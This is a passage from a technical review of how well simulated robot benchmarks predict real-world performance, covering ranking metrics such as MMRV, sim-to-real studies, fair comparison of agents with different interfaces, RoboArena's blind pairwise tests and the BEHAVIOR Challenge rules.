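Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, pointed out problems with both. Pearson's r can change greatly with small differences if all the agents are about equally good, and Spearman's correlation treats every swap of neighbours alike, whether they differ by 1 point or 50. Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, weights each mistake by the real difference between the agents:

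V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts agents i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all N agents of the largest V(i, j) for that agent

A lower value is better, and 0 means that the simulator ranked every pair correctly. Suppose three agents, H, J and K, each run on a real robot and in two simulators.

| | H | J | K | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
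| Real robot | 80% | 76% | 30% | | | |
| Simulator X | 70% | 74% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.027 |
| Simulator Y | 90% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.307 |

Simulator X ranks H and J in the wrong order, but they differ by only 4 points in reality. H and J each have a largest violation of 0.04 and K has none, so the MMRV is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.027. Simulator Y reverses J and K, which differ by 46 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.46 + 0.46) ÷ 3 = 0.307. Someone who relied on Y would choose K over J and get a much worse robot. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 for both simulators because each reverses one adjacent pair.

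Pearson's r depends strongly on which agents are compared. Without K, simulator X would have an r of −1, because it puts H and J in the wrong order. Adding K, which is clearly weaker, raises r to 0.99, although X is no better at telling good agents apart. A high correlation is therefore more impressive when the agents are similar in ability.

None of the three measures requires simulated scores to equal real ones, so a simulator that gave every agent exactly half its real score would still get a perfect result on all three.

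### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran one of the first careful checks of whether simulated results predict real ones. They argued that researchers should judge a simulator by how well it predicts real results, even if it looks unrealistic. They scanned three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Nine navigation agents then attempted the same routes in simulation and on a small wheeled robot, with 405 runs in each setting. The real runs took about 40 hours.

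With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. For SPL, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and simulation ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

Much of the mismatch came from the way the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated agent hit a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something. Agents trained by trial and error had learned to use this sliding to get round corners. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line, so a slide round a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

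Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tested different amounts of random error in the simulated robot's movements. Simulated results matched real-world results best with no sliding and no added error.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| MMRV for SPL, calculated from the published scores | 0.11 | 0.04 |

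Two agents that estimated depth from colour images illustrate the change. One had trained with sliding and the other without it. With sliding on in the simulated room, the agent trained with sliding scored higher, with an SPL of 0.80 against 0.75. On the robot, the agent trained without sliding scored higher, with 0.66 against 0.58. Turning sliding off in the simulator produced the same ranking as on the robot, with 0.58 for the agent trained without sliding and 0.44 for the other.

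The improved figures may be somewhat optimistic because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best matched these nine agents in this room. The real test was also simpler than a test in a home would be. A laser scanner on the robot located it to within about 7 centimetres, so it didn't have to work out its position from camera images.

Adding realism to a simulator can make its predictions worse. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, yet the simulator predicted real-world results best when it left out movement errors. Kadian and colleagues suspected that their model of these errors, which they took from earlier measurements, didn't match the conditions in their test room.

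### Less physics in training

Some of the same researchers asked how realistic a simulator needs to be for training. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained agents to steer four-legged robots to a given point. One version of the simulator calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. The other moved the whole robot directly to its next position once a second, without simulating its legs.

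They then tested the agents on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, in an office lobby and in a scan of the same lobby. Each type of agent made 15 runs in the real lobby. Some of the agents had trained in Habitat and others in iGibson, another simulator of scanned buildings.

| Training | Success in the scanned lobby | Success in the real lobby |
|---|---|---|
| With leg physics, in Habitat | 60% | 40% |
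| With leg physics, in iGibson | 20% | 67% |
| Without leg physics, in Habitat | 93% | 100% |

The agents trained without leg physics did best on the real robot. Truong and colleagues argue that this is because agents trained with physics adapted to details of the simulated legs that differed from Spot's, and because the simpler simulator ran much faster. In a comparison using another robot, agents practised for 500 million steps in three days without leg physics, but only 50 million in seven days with it. Even when the test included leg physics, the agents trained without it had a success rate 12 percentage points higher.

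The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of realism from the effect of practice. With unlimited computing time, the agents trained with physics might have caught up. The choice still makes sense for developers with a fixed budget.

Leaving out the legs worked because Spot comes with software that moves its legs to match the speed and turning rate an agent sets. Truong and colleagues note that the approach would not work for learning to walk or for fine work with a robotic hand. Similarly, training a mug-carrying robot with a magic pointer would make sense only if the robot already had software that grasped reliably.

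A small amount of realism did help when it was based on measurements of the right robot. Truong and colleagues measured how far Spot's movements differed from its commands in 6,000 trials and added similar errors to the simple simulator. The agents still always succeeded, and their SPL rose from 83% to between 88% and 89%. Kadian and colleagues had earlier added errors based on other researchers' measurements, which made the simulator match reality less closely. The first result concerns training and the second testing, but both suggest that simulated errors should be based on the robot and conditions for which researchers want to predict results.

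The table also shows a case where results at one level of realism may not have predicted results at another. The Habitat agents trained with leg physics beat their iGibson counterparts by 40 points in the scanned lobby but trailed them by 27 on the robot. With 15 real runs each, the difference on the robot could be due to chance.

### Finding objects in real homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of finding an object, such as a couch or a potted plant, in an unfamiliar home. Batra and colleagues had wanted this kind of comparison between design philosophies.

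- The modular agent labels objects in its images, places them on a map and uses a learned policy to decide where to search next.
- The classical agent builds the same map but always goes to the nearest unexplored area.
- The end-to-end agent uses one neural network to turn images and the goal into movements.

Each agent made 60 attempts in six homes with a Stretch robot. The simulated test had 1,093 attempts in 20 scanned homes.

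| Agent | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The agents' scores are within 4 points of each other in simulation but up to 67 points apart in reality. The end-to-end agent had learned from images of scanned homes, which looked different from real ones. The other two agents used images only to build a map, and a couch occupies the same place on a map whether the image came from a scan or a camera.

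The drop from 77% to 23% appears to compare two versions of the end-to-end agent. Gervet and colleagues built four versions and tried each one ten times in one home before choosing one for the full test.

| Version | Camera settings in training | Images used to train object labelling | Learning method | Simulation | One real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The benchmark's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 77% | 0% |
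| 2 | The robot's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | The robot's | Real | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | The robot's | Real | Imitation only | 48% | 30% |

Version 4 was then tested in the six homes, where its own score fell from 48% to 23%. This drop is large, but much smaller than the headline figure.

The four versions are stronger evidence that simulated scores can mislead. Each change lowered the simulated score without lowering the real one. A developer who relied on the simulator would have kept version 1, which never succeeded in the real home. The MMRV is 0.275, the highest possible with these real scores. Ten attempts per version are few, but the pattern is consistent with an obvious explanation, that versions 1 and 2 fitted the simulator's cameras and images more closely.

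Even the modular agent, which scored similarly in simulation and in real homes, failed for different reasons in each. In simulation, it often failed because of scan flaws, such as badly reconstructed objects or floors. In real homes, most failures came from depth camera errors, which mirrors and television screens can cause. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would have missed the main cause of failure in real homes.

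### Testing real-world policies in simulation

Agents trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its flaws, as the sliding robots did. Li and colleagues avoided this by testing policies trained on data from real robots. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of existing test scenes for two robot arms, and tried to make the copies just realistic enough to rank the policies correctly.

They first matched the arm's movements by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated hand followed the real one's path. They then matched the images by placing a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copying colours and textures from photographs onto the objects and the robot.

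The table compares three ways to predict the real-world ranking of six policies. The figures are averages over three tasks: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer.

| Method of prediction | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the policy copies demonstrations it has not seen | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| Simulator with many randomized appearances | 0.78 | 0.143 |
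| Simulator matched to the real images | 0.92 | 0.056 |

The matched simulator predicted the real ranking well, though the choice of policies probably helped. Three of the six policies were the same model, RT-1, at different stages of training, including the very beginning. Almost any reasonable test would rank the barely trained version below the finished one.

Li and colleagues also changed one kind of realism at a time. When they altered the fitted stiffness and damping, the MMRV for picking up the can rose from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. Changing the weight of the can or the friction of the gripper altered success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

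Appearance mattered more than these physical details, and matching it only partly could make simulated results less predictive of real ones than not matching it at all. On the drawer task, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with a real background and matched colours on both the drawer and the robot. It rose to 0.142 when only the robot was left unmatched. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistent images confuse the policies.

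One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulator's original robot colours but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the matched versions. To test whether it was really so sensitive to the arm's appearance, the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap. Its performance fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X, as it had in simulation.

These findings mostly concern rigid objects and fairly simple movements. SIMPLER does not include cloth or liquids, and friction could matter much more for inserting a peg or holding a slippery mug.

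### Simulator checks in 2026

Researchers who introduce a new simulator now often report how well its results match those from real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, uses both Pearson's r and MMRV. But a correlation can be across policies, tasks or versions of a scene, and each supports a different conclusion.

The most direct evidence on ranking policies comes from *MolmoSpaces* (2026), the paper on Ai2's newer platform. It compares simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 trials in RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

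*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.91 between simulated and real scores for four policies on three tasks, using generated scenes that resemble real ones without copying them exactly. The calculation includes several difficulty levels for each policy, so part of the correlation may come from harder scenes lowering both scores. That would happen even if the simulator ranked policies poorly, but *WorldComposer* also reports that the policies kept their order.

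*X2Real* (2026) tested one policy, Wall-oss-0.5, in a simulated copy of a real test booth, with the lighting, objects and robot aligned by hand. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 across general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. These figures show how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this policy, but not whether it would rank two policies correctly. When putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but moved differently in the two settings.

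Learned world models could eventually replace some hand-built simulators. A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot will observe next, often as video. Researchers could run policies in a world model and check whether they rank in the same order there as on real robots.

Most current tests of world models score the quality of predictions without acting on them. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and found 43 of this kind and only four that turn predictions into actions. A convincing video is weak evidence that a world model can rank policies. For example, if the model predicts that a mug will stick to any finger that touches it, the video may look fine, but a clumsy policy may get the same score as a careful one.

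### Which realism matters for which prediction?

The earlier example of agents A and B shows when scores with a magic pointer can predict a real ranking. A plans correctly in 95% of attempts and B in 70%, so A scores higher with the pointer. If both send their plans to the same robot arm, which works 80% of the time, A succeeds in 76% of attempts and B in 56%. The order is the same, so the MMRV is 0. If each uses its own arm, B leads by 18 points, as before, and the MMRV is 0.18.

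A test like AsgardBench can therefore help someone choose a planner for a robot that already has good motor software. It is less useful for choosing between complete robots, because they also differ in motor skill, which it doesn't test. Even with the same arm, one planner could require harder movements than another, such as reaching around a kettle for a mug.

The experiments suggest that different predictions need different kinds of realism.

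| What someone wants to predict | What needs to be realistic | What can probably be simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Which planner is best for robots with the same motor software | What the planner sees, what it learns about failures, and how often commands fail | The movement within each command |
| Which navigation agent is best | Collisions, and camera images if the agent acts on them directly | Leg movements, if the robot has reliable walking software |
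| Which policy is best at moving rigid objects | The arm's response to commands, and the appearance of the whole scene | Exact weight and friction |
| Which policy is best at inserting, squeezing or folding things | Probably contact forces and how materials deform | Unclear from these experiments |

How well simulation predicts real-world performance depends as much on the type of agent as on the task. The simulated homes that Gervet and colleagues used predicted the performance of map-building agents reasonably well but that of end-to-end agents very poorly. Researchers who have checked a simulator with one type of agent need to check it again with another type before using it to rank agents of that type.

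An agent's success rate is harder to predict than its rank. In Gervet and colleagues' study, the modular agent outperformed the classical one both in simulation and in real homes, but the simulator underestimated the modular agent's success rate by 9 percentage points. A company that only wants to choose between two robots could tolerate that error, but one that needs to know whether a robot will put away a mug nine times out of ten has to test it in real kitchens.

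## How can agents with different interfaces be compared fairly?

Researchers comparing agents with different interfaces first have to decide which differences, such as a ready-made grasping program, should count in an agent's favour. They can handle such differences with five designs, each used to answer a different question.

| Design | Question it answers | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
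| Separate tracks | Which agent is best among those that follow the same rules? | Organizers have to write and enforce several sets of rules | It gives no ranking across tracks |
| Every agent at every level | How much of a score comes from the agent, the interface and the match between them? | The number of tests multiplies | Many agents can't use every interface |
| Shared adapter | Which agent is best when all of them act through one interface? | Someone has to build and check a converter for each agent | The converter can handicap some agents |
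| One perfect component | What limits this agent's score? | Researchers need access to the agent's parts and to the true state | The effects of the parts don't add up, and a single network has no separate parts |
| Open comparison of whole systems | Which complete system does the job best? | Each team has to supply a full working system | It doesn't show which part earned the score |

### Kinds of fairness

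Contests between people and game-playing programs raise the same problem. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews such contests in chess, Go and video games. According to the paper, people usually call a competition unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. These circumstances vary by game, since physical strength should matter in weightlifting but not in chess. The paper distinguishes seven kinds of fairness, each a matter of degree.

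| Kind | Example from games | Equivalent for robot agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A program reads the health of every unit in sight, while a person has to click on each one | Sensors and privileged information |
| Output | A program names its target directly, while a person moves a mouse | Action interface and body |
| Experience | Time spent playing the game | Practice on the test tasks or similar ones |
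| Knowledge | Books of opening moves | Stored grasps, 3D models, libraries of functions |
| Computation | Power, money or positions searched | Processing time, tokens and cost |
| Psychological | Fear and fatigue | Relevant only if people are the reference |
| Common sense | Knowing that coins are desirable and dragons dangerous | Knowing that a hot pan has a handle for a reason |

Whether a difference matters depends on the skill being tested. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on a person to enter the board position and place its stones. Canaan and colleagues argue that a camera and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player. By the same reasoning, a magic pointer is fair in a test of planning but not in a test of manipulation.

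They conclude that complete fairness between a person and a program would require a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. A similar limit applies to two robot agents, because fully matching their sensors, commands, practice, knowledge and computation would leave little to compare. In contests between people, organizers usually equalize inputs and outputs and treat knowledge and calculation as part of a player's skill. A robot benchmark also has to set which differences to equalize and which to count as skill.

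Experience is especially hard to equalize. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), every language model controls the same simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1, on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This equalizes practice during the test but not what the models learned beforehand.

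Models may differ greatly in that earlier learning. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compares language models' robot ratings with their scores on coding benchmarks. The robot rating of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times the predicted odds. Playground believes that some laboratories now train their models specifically for robot use, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause. If Playground is right, giving each model five practice attempts would not make them equally prepared.

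### Separate tracks

Organizers could divide agents into tracks so that each agent is compared only with similar ones. For example, they could separate pointer agents from arm agents, or agents that receive exact object positions from those that use cameras. Within a track, a higher score is evidence of a better agent to the extent that the rules account for the differences that matter.

Dividing a competition into tracks reduces the number of agents that can be compared with each other. Twenty agents in one competition form 190 pairs. If the organizers divide them into four tracks of five, only 40 of those pairs share a track, and the results don't rank the other 150. Finishing first is also easier in a small track.

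Some agents don't fit into a single track. Larchenko and colleagues' entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge used both a trained policy and GPT-6 Astra, so it would belong partly in a track for VLAs and partly in one for language models. Organizers can add a track for such hybrids, but hybrids can differ from each other as much as they differ from agents in the other tracks.

### Every agent at every level

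Researchers can find out how much the interface matters by testing every agent with every interface on the same tasks. The invented agents A and B from the mug task show how to read the results. A plans better, and B has the more reliable arm.

| | Magic pointer | Full physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 38% | 66.5% |
| Agent B | 70% | 56% | 63% |
| A's lead | +25 | −18 | +3.5 |

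Three quantities summarize the table:

- The agent effect is the difference between the agents' averages: 66.5 − 63 = 3.5 points in A's favour.
- The interface effect is the difference between the interfaces' averages: 82.5 − 47 = 35.5 points in the pointer's favour.
- The interaction is the change in A's lead from one interface to the other: 25 − (−18) = 43 points.

Agent A scores 95% with the pointer and 38% with the arm. If the agent and interface effects were additive, it would score about 84% and 49%. The scores differ from these because the pointer removes A's main weakness.

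An overall ranking would put A first by 3.5 points, but A never leads by 3.5 points. It is either far ahead or well behind. The average also depends on giving the two interfaces equal weight. If the pointer results count for a share w of the total, A's lead is

25w − 18(1 − w) = 43w − 18

so A comes first only if w is above 0.42. When the leader changes with the interface, an overall ranking is meaningless unless there is a reason for the weights. A company whose robots all have arms has such a reason. For that company w is 0, and B is the better choice.

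An interaction doesn't always change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent L succeeds in 80% of attempts with the pointer and 40% with the arm, while agent M succeeds in 40% and 20%. L's lead shrinks from 40 points to 20, an interaction of 20 points, but L is better with both interfaces. The interaction disappears if the scores are compared as ratios, since L succeeds twice as often as M with each interface. However, no rescaling of the scores can remove a change of leader, as with A and B.

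Interactions are also harder to measure precisely than a lead on one interface. With 100 attempts per cell and success rates near 50%, the lead has a standard error of about 7 points. The interaction combines four success rates, so its standard error is about 10 points. Researchers need twice as many attempts per cell to measure the interaction as precisely as the lead.

The tiers of *CaP-X* approximate this design, because a coding agent can write programs with high-level or low-level primitives. A full grid of 12 models, seven tasks and four tiers, with 100 attempts per combination, takes 33,600 attempts. For a wider range of tasks, Fu and colleagues considered running every model too expensive and tested only CaP-Agent0.

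Many agents can't run in every cell of the grid. A VLA has no output that means "pick up the object at this pixel", and a language model that chooses named skills can't control finger forces. A learned policy usually needs new training for each interface, and a developer may train it well for one and badly for another. The grid therefore works better for comparing agents within one family than for comparing a VLA with a coding agent.

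### A shared adapter

An adapter is software that converts each agent's output into the same type of command. One agent might produce joint angles, another hand movements and a third a written instruction, but the robot would receive hand positions from all of them. Researchers can then run every agent on the same robot and tasks without retraining it.

An adapter that converts an agent's commands can change what they do. Suppose a policy learned to move the hand in 1-centimetre movements, each counted from the previous target. To reach a mug 10 centimetres away, it sends ten commands. The adapter instead counts each movement from the hand's measured position. If the arm completes only 80% of each movement before the next command arrives, the hand travels 8 centimetres and closes 2 centimetres short of the mug. The policy may detect the gap in its camera images and send more commands, but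 it then uses more steps than a policy whose native commands match the adapter's.

An adapter can cause other problems:

- It may run at a different rate, so that a movement meant to take a second takes half a second.
- It may reduce a finely controlled gripper to "open" and "closed", which removes an agent's ability to hold fragile objects gently.
- It may supply images from a camera position that the agent never saw in training.

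The spatial benchmark *GEOMIND* tested six VLAs through a common action interface, without training any of them on its tasks. Wang and colleagues caution that the results may depend on how compatible each policy was with that interface. For example, π0.5 had to work with a fixed gripper.

Researchers can estimate the handicap from an adapter by running each agent on a familiar task twice, once with its native interface and once through the adapter. If one agent falls from 90% to 60% and another from 90% to 88%, a 20-point gap between them on the new benchmark is weak evidence of which is better. Training every agent on the same number of demonstrations with the adapter would reduce the handicap, but the score would also measure how quickly each agent adapts.

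A shared control layer can also account for much of an agent's performance. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, says the organizers of a simulated test called RoboColiseum ran four language models through one control framework. When they removed the framework's feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier actions, the system put blocks into a box in two of four layouts, down from all four.

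Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the four models at 76.28%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%. A gap that small could easily reverse with a different framework. The comparison with Paimon, a policy built for robots, is more informative. All four models trailed Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, but the language models did better than Paimon at following instructions and at spatial tasks.

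### One perfect component

Researchers can also compare an agent with an improved version of itself. They replace one part, such as perception, with a perfect substitute and see how much the score rises. Suppose an agent locates the mug correctly in 80% of attempts, plans correctly in 90% and moves correctly in 50%, and these failures are independent. It succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of attempts.

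| Perfect part | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | |
| Perception | 45% | 9 points |
| Planning | 40% | 4 points |
| Movement | 72% | 36 points |

Movement is the main limit, so the developer should improve it first. The gains from perfecting each part separately add up to 49 points, but the agent falls 64 points short of a perfect score. The other 15 points depend on improving parts together. For example, perfect perception adds 9 points at the arm's current reliability but 18 with perfect movement, because the arm no longer fails when the estimates are correct.

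*CaP-X* has such a replacement in tier S1, which provides exact object positions. Fu and colleagues included this tier to separate planning mistakes from vision mistakes.

Another comparison replaces the programmer but keeps the same kinds of perception and motion tools. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs stacked two cubes with a real arm in 76% of attempts. A program written by a person succeeded in 84%, so better programming would probably add only about 8 points. Most of the remaining failures come from the tools, the arm or situations that even the human programmer did not foresee. Each program had 25 attempts, so the 8-point difference is two attempts.

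The method works best for agents made of separate modules. A VLA has no separate planner to replace, so researchers can only change its inputs, as Wang and colleagues did when they marked the target for π0.5. A perfect substitute can also create situations that the other modules were not trained on. If a policy has learned to approach slowly because its position estimates were poor, exact positions may not make it faster.

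### Whole systems and supplied tools

In an open comparison, each team enters a complete system, including its interface. The main argument for this design is the one Batra and colleagues gave for testing from raw sensor readings to physical movement. They wrote that such a test is "agnostic to the choice of approach and internal decomposition".

This is compatible with their rule that only methods at similar levels of abstraction are comparable, as long as the organizers fix the boundary between system and world. Every system receives readings from real or realistically simulated sensors and has to move objects by physical force. Any software in between is part of the entrant's system. An entrant may therefore use a scripted grasp but not a magic pointer, which moves objects without physical force.

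The objection to supplying tools, which also motivated *CaP-X*, is that they obscure how much of the work the agent did itself. Canaan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a program counts as an extension of the person using it, so the same program could choose every move for both sides of a "human versus AI" match. Similarly, a comparison of two language models that hand every task to the same grasping policy would mainly measure how well they word the request.

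Fu and colleagues' comparison of CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs tests both arguments. The systems attempted 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of LIBERO, with either the objects' positions swapped or the task changed.

| System | Object suite: positions | Object suite: task | Goal suite: positions | Goal suite: task | Spatial suite: positions | Spatial suite: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
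| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 17% | 1% | 38% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 22% | 18% | 26% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Averaged over the three suites, π0.5 leads 25% to 20% when positions change, and CaP-Agent0 leads 16% to 1% when the task changes. This is useful as a comparison of systems because it shows that a system given no demonstrations of these tasks could match or beat VLAs trained on such demonstrations once the scenes differed from the training data. It also shows that none of the four systems was close to reliable.

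CaP-Agent0's lead on changed tasks may not hold, because Singh and Kanjilal found an error in the benchmark's software. If π0.5 received the old instructions while CaP-Agent0 received the new ones, they were attempting different tasks. In re-evaluations with the right instructions, π0.5 scored about 25%, higher than CaP-Agent0's 16%, though the averages may cover different suites. So even as a comparison of systems, the table is reliable only for changed positions.

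The results can't show whether a language model is better or worse than a VLA at controlling a robot. CaP-Agent0 calls a segmentation model, SAM 3, and a pointing model, Molmo 2, to find objects, and other supplied software plans its grasps and movements. It also has its library of functions, a model that describes the scene, and further turns to try again if a program fails. The VLAs had none of this and had to turn images directly into movements. In the terms used for games, the systems differed in output, experience, knowledge and computation. Fu and colleagues call CaP-Agent0 "training-free". It wasn't trained on the robot tasks, but other developers had trained its language models and vision tools on very large datasets.

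Several explanations fit the scores. The language model may reason better about a changed instruction, the segmentation model may find moved objects more reliably, or the extra turns may let CaP-Agent0 recover from failed grasps. To test these explanations separately, researchers could give CaP-Agent0 only one turn, replace its language model with a weak one, or let π0.5 try again after the describing model reports a failure. Each experiment would change one part of one system, as in the designs above.

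An open comparison also needs to report how much time and money each completed task takes. In Playground's index of several benchmarks, language models held the top two places on November 23, 2026, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. On RoboDojo-RC's real robots, however, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. A factory could reasonably prefer a less capable policy that acts in seconds.

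### Blind tests on a common robot

*RoboArena* uses the same robot for every entrant and lets them build the rest as they like. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up at seven universities that all had the DROID platform, which consists of a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and one or more cameras beside the robot. Policies run on their developers' own servers, so a company can enter a model without revealing how it works.

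A comparison has five steps:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and reveals only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf".
3. The first policy attempts the task until it finishes or runs out of time.
4. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and the second policy attempts the same task.
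5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why.

Only the two attempts in a pair need matching conditions. The next pair can use a different kitchen and task. That variation would be a flaw in a benchmark that averages success rates, but it helps here because the comparisons cover more situations. Preferences also reflect differences that progress scores miss, since evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster.

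To turn preferences into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B at

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a task. It ignores the task, though, and a comparison on a task that both policies always fail reveals nothing about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that tasks fall into several hidden types:

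P(A beats B) = the sum over all types t of ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t))

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons of type t, τ_t is that type's difficulty, and ψ_At is how much better or worse A does at that type than expected from its general ability. In effect, each term multiplies the chance that A does well by the chance that B does badly.

Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0, and neither has special strengths. On a task of difficulty 0, A does well 73% of the time and B 50%, so A clearly wins in 0.73 × 0.50 = 37% of comparisons and B in 13%. On a task of difficulty 4, both do badly in about 94% of comparisons, and A clearly wins in only 5%. So when neither policy leads on very hard tasks, the model can treat this as weak evidence that they are equal. It estimates all these numbers from the preferences alone, but the researchers have to choose the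 number of types.

To check the method, Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. After each one, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for 4,284 attempts in all. They ranked the policies by average progress over all these attempts and used this ranking as the reference. RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than the ranking from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks with 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference uses the same scenes and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional test does not.

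Using a common robot removes many differences in body, sensors and commands, but it also limits how far the results generalize. The ranking covers one arm and mostly stationary objects, and the best policy on a Franka arm may not be the best on a humanoid. Because evaluators choose their own scenes, RoboArena also can't easily isolate the effect of changing only the camera angle or an object's position. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for that.

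By June 2026 the leaderboard mattered enough for companies to publicize their places. Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led with 1,924 points. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and its DreamZero had 1,763. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, Spirit's 43-point lead means it would win about 56% of comparisons with Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, so a modest number of comparisons would not be enough to show which is better.

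Later that month the maintainers reported a more serious problem. They had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). Teams get their own policies tested by evaluating others', and some had often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* The maintainers also began to mark policies with few comparisons, including Spirit's.

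Even when evaluators don't know which policy is which, unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking if evaluators tend to stop for reasons related to the result. Suppose two policies are equally good, but evaluators abandon half of the comparisons that the first one is losing. The first policy would then win 50 of every 75 completed comparisons, or 67%. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not tested the system against evaluators who set out to manipulate it.

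RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, avoids this problem because Nvidia's staff run every test. That limits the number of entrants, and it means a company with its own models on the leaderboard also controls the tests. Nvidia reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, which is some evidence that neither benchmark's way of running tests has badly distorted the order of the policies tested on both.

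## What can the BEHAVIOR Challenge scores of 2025 and 2026 be used to compare?

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an open annual competition, first held in 2025, that compares whole systems. Simulated robots do complete household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has to move between rooms, use both hands and sometimes slice or cook things. People steering it by remote control average about six minutes per task. The organizers supply 200 recordings of people doing each task.

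Each team tests its system on ten public layouts per task, and the organizers rerun the leading entries on hidden layouts. The ranking uses Q, the partial-credit score. These scores can rank complete systems entered in the same year, but they are much weaker evidence of whether one kind of agent controls a robot better than another.

### The two rulebooks

| Rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100, including the same 50 |
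| Houses | 3 | 7 |
| Tracks | Standard and privileged | One |
| Sensors in the test | Standard: colour, depth, true segmentation and body readings. Privileged: anything the simulator knows | Colour, depth and body readings |
| Time limit | 2 times the mean human duration | 1.5 times the mean human duration |
| Robot | Galaxea R1Pro, with two arms | Any robot OmniGibson supports |
| Controllers | Entrant's choice | Entrant's choice |
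| Grasping mode | Not mentioned | Entrant's choice |
| Hidden layouts per task | 10 | 20 |

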